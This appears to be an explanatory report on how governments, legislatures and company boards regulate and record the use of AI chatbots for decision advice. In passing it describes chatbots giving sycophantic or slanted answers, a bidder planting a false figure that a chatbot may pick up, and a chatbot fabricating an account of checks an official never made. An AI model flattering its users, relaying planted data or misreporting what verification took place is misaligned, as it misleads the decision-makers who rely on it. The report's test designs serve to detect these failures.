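Submissions, the papers in which officials advise ministers, have a separate rule. Murray (2026), in *Ministers*, explains that officials may use AI to draft them but must read the draft for accuracy and relevance and check that all sources are verified. The rule appears in the AI Knowledge Hub, an online collection of guidance. Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament in March 2026 that the hub had replaced the government's AI Playbook. Three months later, Jones and Malhotra were still citing the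 Playbook as current guidance. Busy officials may make the same mistake as these ministers' offices.

It is unclear what would happen to a minister who broke these rules. The Ministerial Code sets standards of conduct for all ministers, according to the Institute for Government's *Ministerial code*, but the prime minister decides what to do about a breach. Andy Burnham's government could also change the rules. The written answers date from June 2026, a month before he became prime minister. He then dismissed Kendall, promoted Narayan to attend Cabinet and dissolved their department, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*.

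Scotland's government, which sets its own rules, told civil servants not to give a chatbot anything they would not happily share with the public, as Villegas (2025) reports in *Scottish civil servants told not to discuss policy with ChatGPT*. But it sent ministers and officials no new guidance on ChatGPT after the Kyle story broke, according to its reply to an information request (Scottish Government, 2025).

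Irish government departments differ on whether staff may use AI for the same task, according to ministers' answers to parliamentary questions reported by The Irish Times. The Department of Transport lets staff use AI for first drafts of some official documents. The Department of Foreign Affairs forbids staff from using it to generate policy documents, and the Department of Health bars it from official work without an approved business case. Several departments also forbid using AI for speeches and replies to parliamentary questions. The answers cover what departments and their staff may do, but not whether ministers may ask a chatbot for advice themselves.

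The Irish rules mainly control who writes a document, but AI can also influence a document that a person writes. The Department of Public Expenditure allows AI for background research but not for writing memoranda for the government. Suppose an official follows this rule by asking a chatbot for the options on a rail depot and then writing every word of the memorandum herself. If the chatbot left out the best option, the memorandum probably will too.

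A 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, requires each American executive agency to write its own policy on generative AI. It also requires testing, an impact assessment and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must stop using high-impact systems that don't comply unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. If a cabinet secretary asked a chatbot whether to reorganise her department, that use probably wouldn't count as high-impact. Senior officials can also obtain exceptions, as the acting head of the cybersecurity agency CISA did before he uploaded contracting documents to ChatGPT.

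### Congress and its staff

The US House of Representatives announced its AI policy in September 2024. According to the Committee on House Administration, the published guardrails require that decisions with a significant impact "ultimately rest with human experts". Current House guidance also bars people from entering constituents' details into AI tools, using AI to make deepfakes or personnel decisions, or letting it finalise legislation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post investigation based on internal policies and more than two dozen interviews, reports these rules.

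The Senate cleared three chatbots for use with its official data in March 2026. 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* prints the announcement, which describes Copilot as useful for research, analysis and preparing briefing material. The announcement refers staff to the Senate's AI policy for the limits. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* points out that this policy is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the Senate restricts taking advice from chatbots.

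Both chambers of Congress allow elected members to use chatbots, and some members treat them as advisers. Senator Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives, and told the Post that it was like talking to an expert, though one who might not be completely correct. The POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, offers offices a template, *Generative AI Use Policy*, that bars AI from replacing human judgment on policy positions or votes. Each office decides whether to adopt it, so a senator who does is setting a rule for himself.

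Enforcement looks weak. House staff who break the rules can lose access to AI tools, lose their jobs or go to prison, but nobody the Post asked knew of any formal discipline. Detection depends largely on staff reporting a colleague or themselves, and most of those interviewed did not know the rules. Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, told a House subcommittee that staff at every training session she ran were unsure what they were allowed to do. Wilson, who works for POPVOX, was asking for money for a new training office and so had a reason to stress the confusion, but the Post's interviews support her account.

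Senator Elissa Slotkin goes further by requiring her staff to take AI training and barring them from using AI to generate final products such as speeches. Her office also carries out unannounced spot checks, which are more likely than self-reporting to catch violations, though nobody has published the results.

### Rules based on the data

At Australia's Finance Department, the tools staff may use depend on the classification of the data, not on the task, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*. Staff may enter only non-sensitive information into public chatbots. Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance* reports that the department's guidance also reserves final decisions for people.

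A rule against sharing classified information with chatbots is fairly easy to follow, because officials already classify their documents. But it does less to protect their judgment, because a chatbot can give slanted advice even when the question, such as whether to cancel a depot, may contain no classified facts.

### When may directors rely on advice?

Suppose the five directors considering a takeover rely on an AI briefing that omits the rival's large loan. They approve the purchase, the loan falls due, and shareholders sue. In most places, a court would look at how the directors reached their decision and would not hold them liable just because it turned out badly.

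| Law | Directors' own duty | Protection for relying on others |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated | To inform themselves and act with care; courts generally require gross negligence for a breach | Section 141(e) protects good-faith reliance on company records, officers, employees, board committees and carefully selected experts |
| UK Companies Act 2006 | To exercise independent judgment (section 173) and reasonable care, skill and diligence (section 174) | No equivalent list; a court considers whether the reliance was reasonable |
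| Australia's Corporations Act 2001 | To act with care and diligence (section 180) | Section 189 presumes that reliance on employees, experts, fellow directors or committees is reasonable, if it is in good faith and follows an independent assessment |

None of these laws stops directors from taking advice. In Britain they can follow a consultant's recommendation without breaching their duty of independent judgment, as long as they make the decision themselves. Section 174 sets a minimum standard for anyone in the role and raises it for directors with special knowledge. A finance director would therefore find it harder than her colleagues to explain why she missed the loan.

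Smith v. Van Gorkom, a 1985 case, shows the limits of Delaware's protection. Trans Union's directors approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive. Delaware's Supreme Court held that section 141(e) did not protect them. The chief executive had proposed the price and knew little about the terms of the merger agreement, and the directors had not asked about his part in setting the price. The directors of the takeover company would be in a similar position if they accepted a fluent AI summary without asking where its valuation came from. Since 1986, however, Delaware has let companies exempt directors from paying damages for most failures of care.

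Australian courts have been strict about directors reading the documents they approve. In 2011 the Federal Court found that directors of the Centro shopping-centre group had breached their duties by approving accounts that listed about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The directors had relied on management and the auditors, but the judge held that they should have read and understood the accounts themselves, and that they could have controlled how much information they received. A director who reads only a chatbot's summary of the accounts would struggle to show that her case is different.

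### Can a chatbot count as an adviser?

A chatbot probably doesn't qualify as an expert under the Delaware or Australian provisions. Both refer to a person with professional or expert competence, and a chatbot is not legally a person. No court appears to have ruled on this.

A chatbot's provider is a company and therefore a legal person, but a director's claim that it was her adviser seems weak. The provider never agreed to advise her on a takeover, and providers' terms commonly warn users not to treat answers as a substitute for professional advice. She would also have to show that her own company took reasonable care in choosing the provider for that kind of question. Buying a general office licence would hardly be enough.

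The way the text reaches the board may therefore matter more than who or what wrote it. If the finance director uses AI to draft a report, checks it and presents it as her own, her colleagues are protected because they are relying on an officer of the company. A colleague who gets the same text from a chatbot on his phone does not have that protection. The colleagues could still lose it if they knew that nobody had checked the report, because their reliance would no longer be in good faith or reasonable. In Australia, they would also have to assess the report for themselves to be protected.

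British law has no list of approved advisers, so a court need not decide whether a chatbot counts as one. It can treat the chatbot's answer like any other information and consider whether a reasonably careful director would have relied on it. Such a director might rely on a chatbot for a competitor's opening hours, but would need to do more before deciding to buy the competitor.

The duty of care could eventually require directors to use AI. If most boards start using it to search an acquisition target's accounts, and it reliably finds loans that directors miss, a shareholder might argue that a board was careless not to use it. The shareholder would need good evidence that the tool improves decisions, which is still scarce for work like this.

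Directors' institutes have so far concentrated on practical matters. In a joint statement on board minutes, the Australian Institute of Company Directors and the Governance Institute of Australia accept that AI may help with a draft but leave people responsible for the result. For board papers, institutes generally advise directors to use only tools the company has approved, to keep confidential papers out of public chatbots and not to substitute a summary for the papers. The last point is the hardest to follow, since directors turn to summaries because the papers are too long. A board could shorten its papers, or agree which pages everyone must read in full, such as the accounts and the terms of a deal.

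### AI systems with a seat on the board

Two state-linked companies have announced AI systems for their boards. In 2024 Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company (IHC) appointed a system called Aiden Insight as a board observer. It can analyse data and comment at meetings but has no vote, so its formal role is advisory.

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced in October 2025 that a system called SKAI would join its board as an independent member with a vote. Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies reserves board seats for individuals, so SKAI's vote probably would not stand if a decision depended on it and somebody challenged it. Delaware and Australia also require directors to be human. Britain allows a company to be a director if at least one director is human, but software is neither a company nor a human.

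An AI system that speaks first at a board meeting but has no vote could sway more decisions than one that votes silently at the end. One vote rarely decides anything on a large board, but the first speaker can anchor every director who follows. Nobody can sue an AI member, disqualify it from future boards, or rely on what it says about its conflicts of interest. If a board wants such a system, the chair could wait to hear from it until the directors have written down their own views. The chair should also find out who chose the system's data and instructions, because that person may have gained some of the influence that the company attributes to the AI.

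### Is "a human must check the output" specific enough?

Most of these rules require some form of human oversight. This requirement settles who is to blame for a mistake, but it usually doesn't specify what the reviewer should check, against what, or for how long.

A general duty can achieve little, as a case from the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna shows. In 2026 a member of her staff pasted a chatbot's answer into the public summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill. The first line was garbled and included a time and the words "Claude responded". Human involvement did not prevent this error, though anyone who read that line could have seen it. A slanted shortlist would have been far harder to spot. General warnings to be careful also seem to do little.

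Part of the problem is time. Suppose a briefing contains 40 factual claims and each takes four minutes to trace to its source. Checking them all would take 160 minutes, but an official with half an hour can check only seven. If one claim is false and she picks seven at random, she has a 17.5 percent chance of finding it (7 ÷ 40). If she instead checks the seven figures that the recommendation depends on, she will cover every one that could reverse the decision, though she may miss a harmless error elsewhere.

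The British rule on submissions is better than most because it sets a specific task, which is to verify every source. An official who does this will catch an invented report and probably a misread table. She may still miss an option that the AI left out, a leading question that produced the draft, or a false figure that a bidder planted in a genuine source. Australia's requirement of an "independent assessment" covers more of these failures but doesn't specify how a director should make one.

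A workable rule would name the person responsible and require her to trace the decisive figures to original documents, read the question the AI was asked, and look for missing options. It would also set out in advance what happens if she runs out of time. If the decision can wait, the briefing should wait until she has finished. Nobody has tested such a rule against vaguer ones, but officials could at least tell whether they had followed it.

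### Do bans push people onto private phones?

Critics of strict rules argue that people who can't use AI at work will use it on their own devices, where the employer has no control over the data. Some reports support this. Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* cites David Black's observation that many British civil servants use ChatGPT on their personal phones. Samuel Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, told NOTUS that House staff use AI daily whatever the official policy.

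Approved tools can also be slow to arrive or limited in what they do. Wilson told Congress that authorising a new tool in the House can take more than a year. The House's version of Copilot won't criticise a party or politician, though such criticism is a large part of many congressional offices' work. Staff who want help attacking the other party therefore have a reason to use a different tool. About half of the House's 6,000 Copilot licences were in use by August 2026, but that figure doesn't show what the other staff were using.

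However, these are impressions, and none compares behaviour before and after a ban. British civil servants have approved tools, so if many still use chatbots on their phones, a good alternative does not solve the problem by itself. Some people may prefer the product they know. A ban may also reduce the most dangerous uses without stopping the rest, because an official who uses ChatGPT on her phone to improve an email might still hesitate to upload a contract.

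Records of training and discipline don't show whether people follow the rules either. Lloyd reports that over 221,000 British civil servants took part in an AI learning programme between October 2025 and February 2026, but that figure measures only participation. The absence of known disciplinary cases in Congress could mean that everyone complies or that nobody checks, and the interviews make the second explanation much more likely.

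A government could get better evidence by introducing an approved tool in randomly chosen offices first and anonymously asking staff in all offices what they use on their own phones. If private use fell only where the tool was available, providing access would be a large part of the solution. The survey should include ministers, since they are the hardest people for a junior security officer to correct. Until someone runs such a trial, the safer policy is probably to offer a capable approved tool, ban only the uses that would do serious harm, and apply the same limits to ministers and their staff.

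## What should a decision record say about the AI's part?

A decision record should show what the team asked the AI, what the AI contributed, what the team accepted or rejected, and what each member thought beforehand. People write the record when they make the decision, and they include the options, evidence, reasons and names of those responsible. Colleagues can then check the reasoning, and the team can learn from the decision later. Writing a record is less certain to improve the decision itself. That seems to depend on who will read it, and on whether the writer knows who will read it before making up her mind.

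### Why keep one?

Writing down reasons can make people think before they commit. An official who has to enter a source for the depot's 48 million cost figure may discover she doesn't have one. A colleague can also check the entry.

A record makes it easier to judge a decision later by more than its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, found that people rated the same medical decision worse when they learned it had turned out badly. Suppose sound decisions succeed 70 percent of the time and careless ones 50 percent, and half of a board's decisions are sound. If one fails, there is still a 37.5 percent chance that it was sound (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5)). A note showing that nobody read the accounts would be much stronger evidence of carelessness than the failure.

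A board can learn more from results when it has recorded forecasts for many decisions. If it gave each of ten purchases a 70 percent chance of success and only three succeeded, it was probably too optimistic. If the forecasts were accurate and the outcomes independent, there would be only about a 1 percent chance of three or fewer successes.

A record is also useful when bad advice comes to light late. If a ministry learns that a bidder planted a false figure on a web page, or that a provider slanted one version of its model, it can look up every decision that used that page or version. The record wouldn't have caught either problem at the time.

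### AlgorithmWatch's seven steps

Helming and Marsh wrote *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (2026) for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that studies automated decision-making. It offers guidelines for politicians and officials who use chatbots to inform decisions. They argue that checking a chatbot's facts is not enough. A chatbot asked for the best way to reduce traffic congestion might recommend charging drivers because that is efficient, or expanding public transport because that is fair. Both answers can be factually defensible, but each favours a different policy.

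The guidelines have seven steps:

1. Decide whether the use is in scope. It is if the chatbot could affect the goal, whose interests matter most, the explanation of causes, the options and trade-offs, or the justification. Copying data into a table is usually out of scope, though someone should still check the copy.
2. Name one owner, who works with the chatbot and answers for what the team accepts from it, and a different person to check the work.
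3. Make sure both know how a chatbot can narrow or steer an argument.
4. Have the owner challenge the answers, for example by rewording the prompt, searching without AI or asking experts.
5. Have the owner keep a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what the team accepted or doubted, and which other framings and options it considered.
6. Have the checker read the record, and send the work back if it shows no real challenge.
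7. Review a sample of outputs and records from time to time, looking for problems that recur.

In the worked example, Alex, a fictional transport official, first lists the main stakeholders and trade-offs from the department's own files. Alex sends the list to a manager, Morgan, before opening the chatbot, and marks everything added afterwards. Morgan can then see where the chatbot changed Alex's view, and concludes that the chatbot had too much influence on the shortlist. Morgan plans to ask outside experts for their own proposals before showing them the draft.

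Nearly every question a leader asks about a decision would be in scope, but this is manageable because Helming and Marsh want one record for each piece of work, not each prompt. Checking the work is a harder problem. In their example, a senior person checks a junior one, but when a minister uses the chatbot herself, nobody in her department outranks her. The guidelines also allow a specialist to check, but that person would need the permanent secretary's support to send a minister's work back.

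### The swap test

Helming and Marsh suggest a "swap test" for sycophancy, in which the owner asks the question again with a different stated concern or audience and checks whether the recommendation or the trade-offs change materially. For the depot, an official could write one prompt as if the minister favours the project and another as if she opposes it, keeping everything else identical.

Otherwise the two answers could differ for good reason, as Gemini's may have done in the South Korean dispute. In the worked example, the chatbot switches from charging drivers to expanding public transport when Alex asks how to limit costs for low-income commuters. The change shows how much the goal affects the answer, but it isn't evidence of sycophancy.

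Chance can also change an answer. If a chatbot recommends the depot 70 percent of the time whatever the minister seems to want, two answers will disagree 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The official should therefore run each version perhaps ten times in fresh sessions. Nine approvals from the favourable prompt and three from the hostile one would be hard to attribute to chance.

A similar test is to change the supposed author of an argument, say from a charity to a think tank, and see whether the chatbot's assessment changes. Neither test would expose a planted figure or a slant that affects every version of the prompt equally.

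### Does having to justify a decision improve it?

Having to explain a judgment can improve it, but only under fairly narrow conditions. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgments to someone. They concluded that self-critical thinking is most likely when people learn of this before they form an opinion, and when they face an audience that

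- has views they don't know,
- wants accuracy,
- cares more about how they decided than about the result,
- is reasonably well informed, and
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

Other conditions encourage defensive paperwork. People who know what position their audience wants tend to shift towards it, which takes little thought. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments that justify what they did. An official has reason to do both when filling in the record for a manager who is known to support the depot, after the minister has announced it.

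People can also spend extra effort on the wrong information. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, found that people who had to justify their predictions were influenced more by irrelevant details, and a long AI briefing contains many of these.

Three later experiments weakened the case for judging only the process. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) compared people who had to justify their process with people who answered for their results. Those who justified their process made better judgments when each clue contributed independently to the answer, but not when the clues interacted. Clues often interact in a takeover. For example, a loan matters more if the chief engineer is leaving.

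In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Accountable forecasters did better than others, and those who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning. But accountability for reasoning made people share more useful knowledge. A board could get some of both benefits by reviewing its reasoning soon after the decision and scoring its forecasts later.

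The evidence closest to AI advice comes from flight simulators. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students using an automated aid made fewer errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. In an earlier study of 25 airline pilots, Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that making pilots accountable had no clear effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the study had made them so, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Experienced leaders may resemble the pilots more than the students.

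It is unclear whether anyone has tested AI decision records themselves. Helming and Marsh report no trial of their seven steps. To test the records well, researchers could give teams the same briefing with known errors, tell a random half beforehand that a neutral colleague will read their record, and measure both overreliance and underreliance on the AI.

Such a test should also check who wrote the records. An official can ask the chatbot to describe how she challenged its advice, and get a convincing account of checks that never happened. The checker should see the saved conversation, and could ask her to explain in person one suggestion she rejected.

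### A record for the takeover

The table shows a record that the five directors considering a takeover might keep. Some of the entries come from the board's scoring method, in which directors rate each aspect of the rival before seeing the AI's ratings.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Decision and people | Whether to buy the rival at its asking price of 80 million. Owner: head of strategy. Checker: company secretary. |
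| Options | Buy at the asking price, offer less, or do nothing. The AI added a fourth: license the rival's technology. |
| AI system | Approved chatbot, version 4.2, business account, 14 October 2026. Web search and memory off. |
| Prompts | "Score this company from 0 to 100 on each of these four aspects, with reasons." Swap test: ten runs written as if we favoured the deal and ten as if we opposed it. Average scores differed by 3 points or less. Full chat saved. |
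| Sources | Rival's 2025 accounts and its main contracts, which the rival supplied. The finance director traced the loan to note 14 and confirmed it with the lender. |
| Scores for finances before the AI | Chair 65, chief executive 75, finance 70, operations 60, independent director 70. Other scores attached. |
| What changed | Average for finances fell from 68 to 46 because the AI found a loan of 15 million due in 2027. Average for technology fell from 60 to 43 because the independent director reported that the chief engineer is leaving. The AI did not know this. |
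| AI advice rejected | Score of 75 for ease of combining. It assumed that both companies use the same ordering software, but the rival replaced its software in 2025. |
| Dissent | The operations director voted against. She expects combining the companies to take two years, not one. |
| Decision and reasons | Offer 62 million, on condition that the chief engineer stays for a year. The price allows for the loan and the cost of new software. |
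| Forecast and review | 70 percent chance that annual costs are at least 5 million lower by the review on 15 October 2027. |

The entry on what changed separates the AI's contribution from the independent director's. Without it, a later reader might credit the chatbot with both warnings or blame it for a price that depended mostly on the board's own judgment. The version and date matter because a provider can change a model without changing its name.

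The record would show that the documents came from the seller, so a reviewer would know where to look for false accounts, even though the record itself would not reveal them. If the chief executive's request for the AI summary had come by email, the record should also state how the head of strategy confirmed that the email was genuine.

### When a chat becomes a federal record

The US Federal Records Act covers government agencies. In *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers*, Fischer (2026) announced guidance in August on applying it to AI. According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI system does not by itself create a federal record. Whether the material is a record depends on what the agency does with it, including whether officials relied on it in a decision, shared it or put it into the agency's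 systems.

A prompt is likely to be a record if an official saves it in an agency system and either circulates it or uses it for official purposes beyond her own convenience. An answer is likely to be a record if someone saves it in an agency system and uses it for official business. Research that nobody uses, or a chat history that an official keeps only to refresh her memory, is probably not a record. In one of the guidance's examples, an employee's chats with a chatbot are probably not records because she explores topics for a paper, then changes her focus and neither shares nor uses the answers.

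This leaves a gap for senior people. Suppose a cabinet secretary reads a chatbot's answer on her phone, changes her mind about a project and tells her staff the decision. Her reliance on the answer counts towards making it a record. But she never saved it in an agency system, and the National Archives does not necessarily regard material held only by the provider as "received" by the agency. Her agency should document the decision, but the file might not mention the chatbot.

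Even a prompt that counts as a record may not be kept. Agencies can destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists. An agency could therefore keep the final memorandum but destroy the leading question that produced it. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* adds that agencies decide for themselves when personal convenience becomes official use, which leaves plenty of room for interpretation.

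In *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (2026, in the legal journal Just Security), Ramzanali and Mullins argue that agencies effectively insulate their decisions from oversight by not creating records of their AI interactions. The criticism seems right for consequential decisions. Keeping every trivial query would make the important ones harder to find, but an agency could keep the prompts that shaped a decision for as long as it keeps the decision's file.

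Some local governments already go further. King County, in Washington State, treats both prompts and answers about county business as public records.

### Can the public ask for the chats?

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies. No federal appeals court has yet ruled directly on ChatGPT histories, according to the National Law Review. Under the Supreme Court's existing test, material counts as an agency record only if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives.

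A chat on an agency's own system is the easiest kind to request, because officials used it and the agency can export it. An appeals court held that automatically generated browser histories were not agency records where agencies had not used them and employees largely controlled whether to keep them. That precedent is less encouraging for requesters. A chat on a personal account may count as an agency record if the official used it for agency business and the agency can retrieve it. If only the provider has a copy, FOIA generally doesn't require the agency to obtain it.

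In January 2026, Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records treated some unshared ChatGPT conversations as working papers exempt from disclosure, but did not let the governor's office withhold all the conversations that staff had shared or reviewed in a pilot. That rule protects people who are thinking aloud, but it also gives them a reason not to share their chats with someone who could check them.

Even if a chat is an agency record, the agency may be able to withhold it. FOIA has exemptions for classified information, legal advice and discussions that come before a decision, among other things.

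### President Trump's reported use of Grok

White House records come under a different law, the Presidential Records Act of 1978. That law became central to a dispute over President Donald Trump's reported use of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. In October 2026 TIME reported that Trump had spent hours questioning Grok during an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) attributes the account to an official who was there. Trump reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many would probably celebrate.

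Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, wrote to Trump about this on 28 October (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They begin by asking whether he has been seeking Grok's advice. On the second page they treat this as settled and allege that he consulted Grok but not Congress about the operation. They argue that chatbots are error-prone, insecure and open to manipulation by their owners, and that all prompts and answers from official work belong to the United States.

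They also cite a deadly American strike on an Iranian school and a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship as examples of relying too much on AI. *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) points out that neither case shows that Grok played any role.

American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, but no evidence has emerged that Grok determined the operation. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* notes that Washington had already imposed a maritime blockade and designated Maduro's government a terrorist organisation, so there were other reasons to expect action. Many Venezuelans reportedly celebrated, which makes Grok's reported forecast look good but doesn't show that the forecast affected the decision or that the operation was wise. A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all the records the law requires.

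A decision record could have settled part of this by showing the exact question, the version of Grok, and what Trump and his advisers thought before anyone asked the chatbot. If advisers had already recommended the operation in November, the chatbot's influence would look small.

Raskin and Garcia asked for a private briefing by 11 November. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* lists some of the topics, including how the White House logs chats and whether providers can keep them or train models on them. The two also wanted a description of Trump's own use, including in the presence of outsiders such as Musk. If Musk typed the questions on his own phone, for example, the White House may never have had a copy.

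The legal duty they rely on is in dispute. In April 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional. A lawyer rejects that view in Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional*. In May Judge John Bates ordered White House staff to keep their official records (Polantz and Sneed, 2026, *Judge halts White House’s rollback of presidential records-retention policies*). The order covers the president's office but not Trump personally, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act*. A prompt that an aide typed is therefore more firmly protected than one the president typed.

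The administration appealed, and its lawyer faced hard questioning in October (Foretek, 2026, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*). The case could still reach the Supreme Court. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November and will gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), but they won't be able to obtain chats that nobody kept.

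### Candour and disclosure

People may write less honestly if they expect their words to appear in court or in a newspaper. The Trump administration argues that the records law could discourage advisers from speaking frankly to the president, according to KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). The administration has an obvious interest in the claim, but Lerner and Tetlock's review gives it some support. A hostile newspaper or an opposing lawyer cares mostly about a bad result, and officials can easily guess what such a reader wants to find.

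But successors lose a lot if nothing is written down. John Bellinger, a legal adviser in George W. Bush's White House, told KJZZ that he and his colleagues sometimes requested President Clinton's papers to learn what Clinton had discussed with foreign leaders.

The law already protects some candour by delaying or limiting disclosure. A president can keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years after leaving office. Governments can also claim legal privileges, as the Justice Department did when it refused to release its memo on accepting an aircraft from Qatar. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* reports that a judge rejected two such claims in a case about another memo, so an adviser can't be sure that a privilege claim will succeed. Privilege claims can also hide advice that the public has good reason to see.

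Companies face a similar choice. In a lawsuit, the operations director's recorded dissent could be evidence that the board knew combining the companies would be slow. But the same record would show that the directors found the loan, checked it and lowered their offer, the kind of care courts look for. A board with no record would have to rely on memory, and its chats might still be obtained from the provider or someone's phone.

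A board can reduce the risk by keeping the record short and factual, and by asking its lawyers for legal advice separately. It should decide in advance how long to keep the full chats and apply that rule to every decision, but stop deleting chats once it expects a lawsuit. Deleting only the embarrassing chats would look like concealment and might be illegal.

Prior views and dissent need the most protection, because nervous members will soften those entries first. A cabinet could circulate the reasons for dissent without names and leave the named version with its secretary. A leak would then do less damage, though in a small cabinet colleagues will often guess who wrote what.
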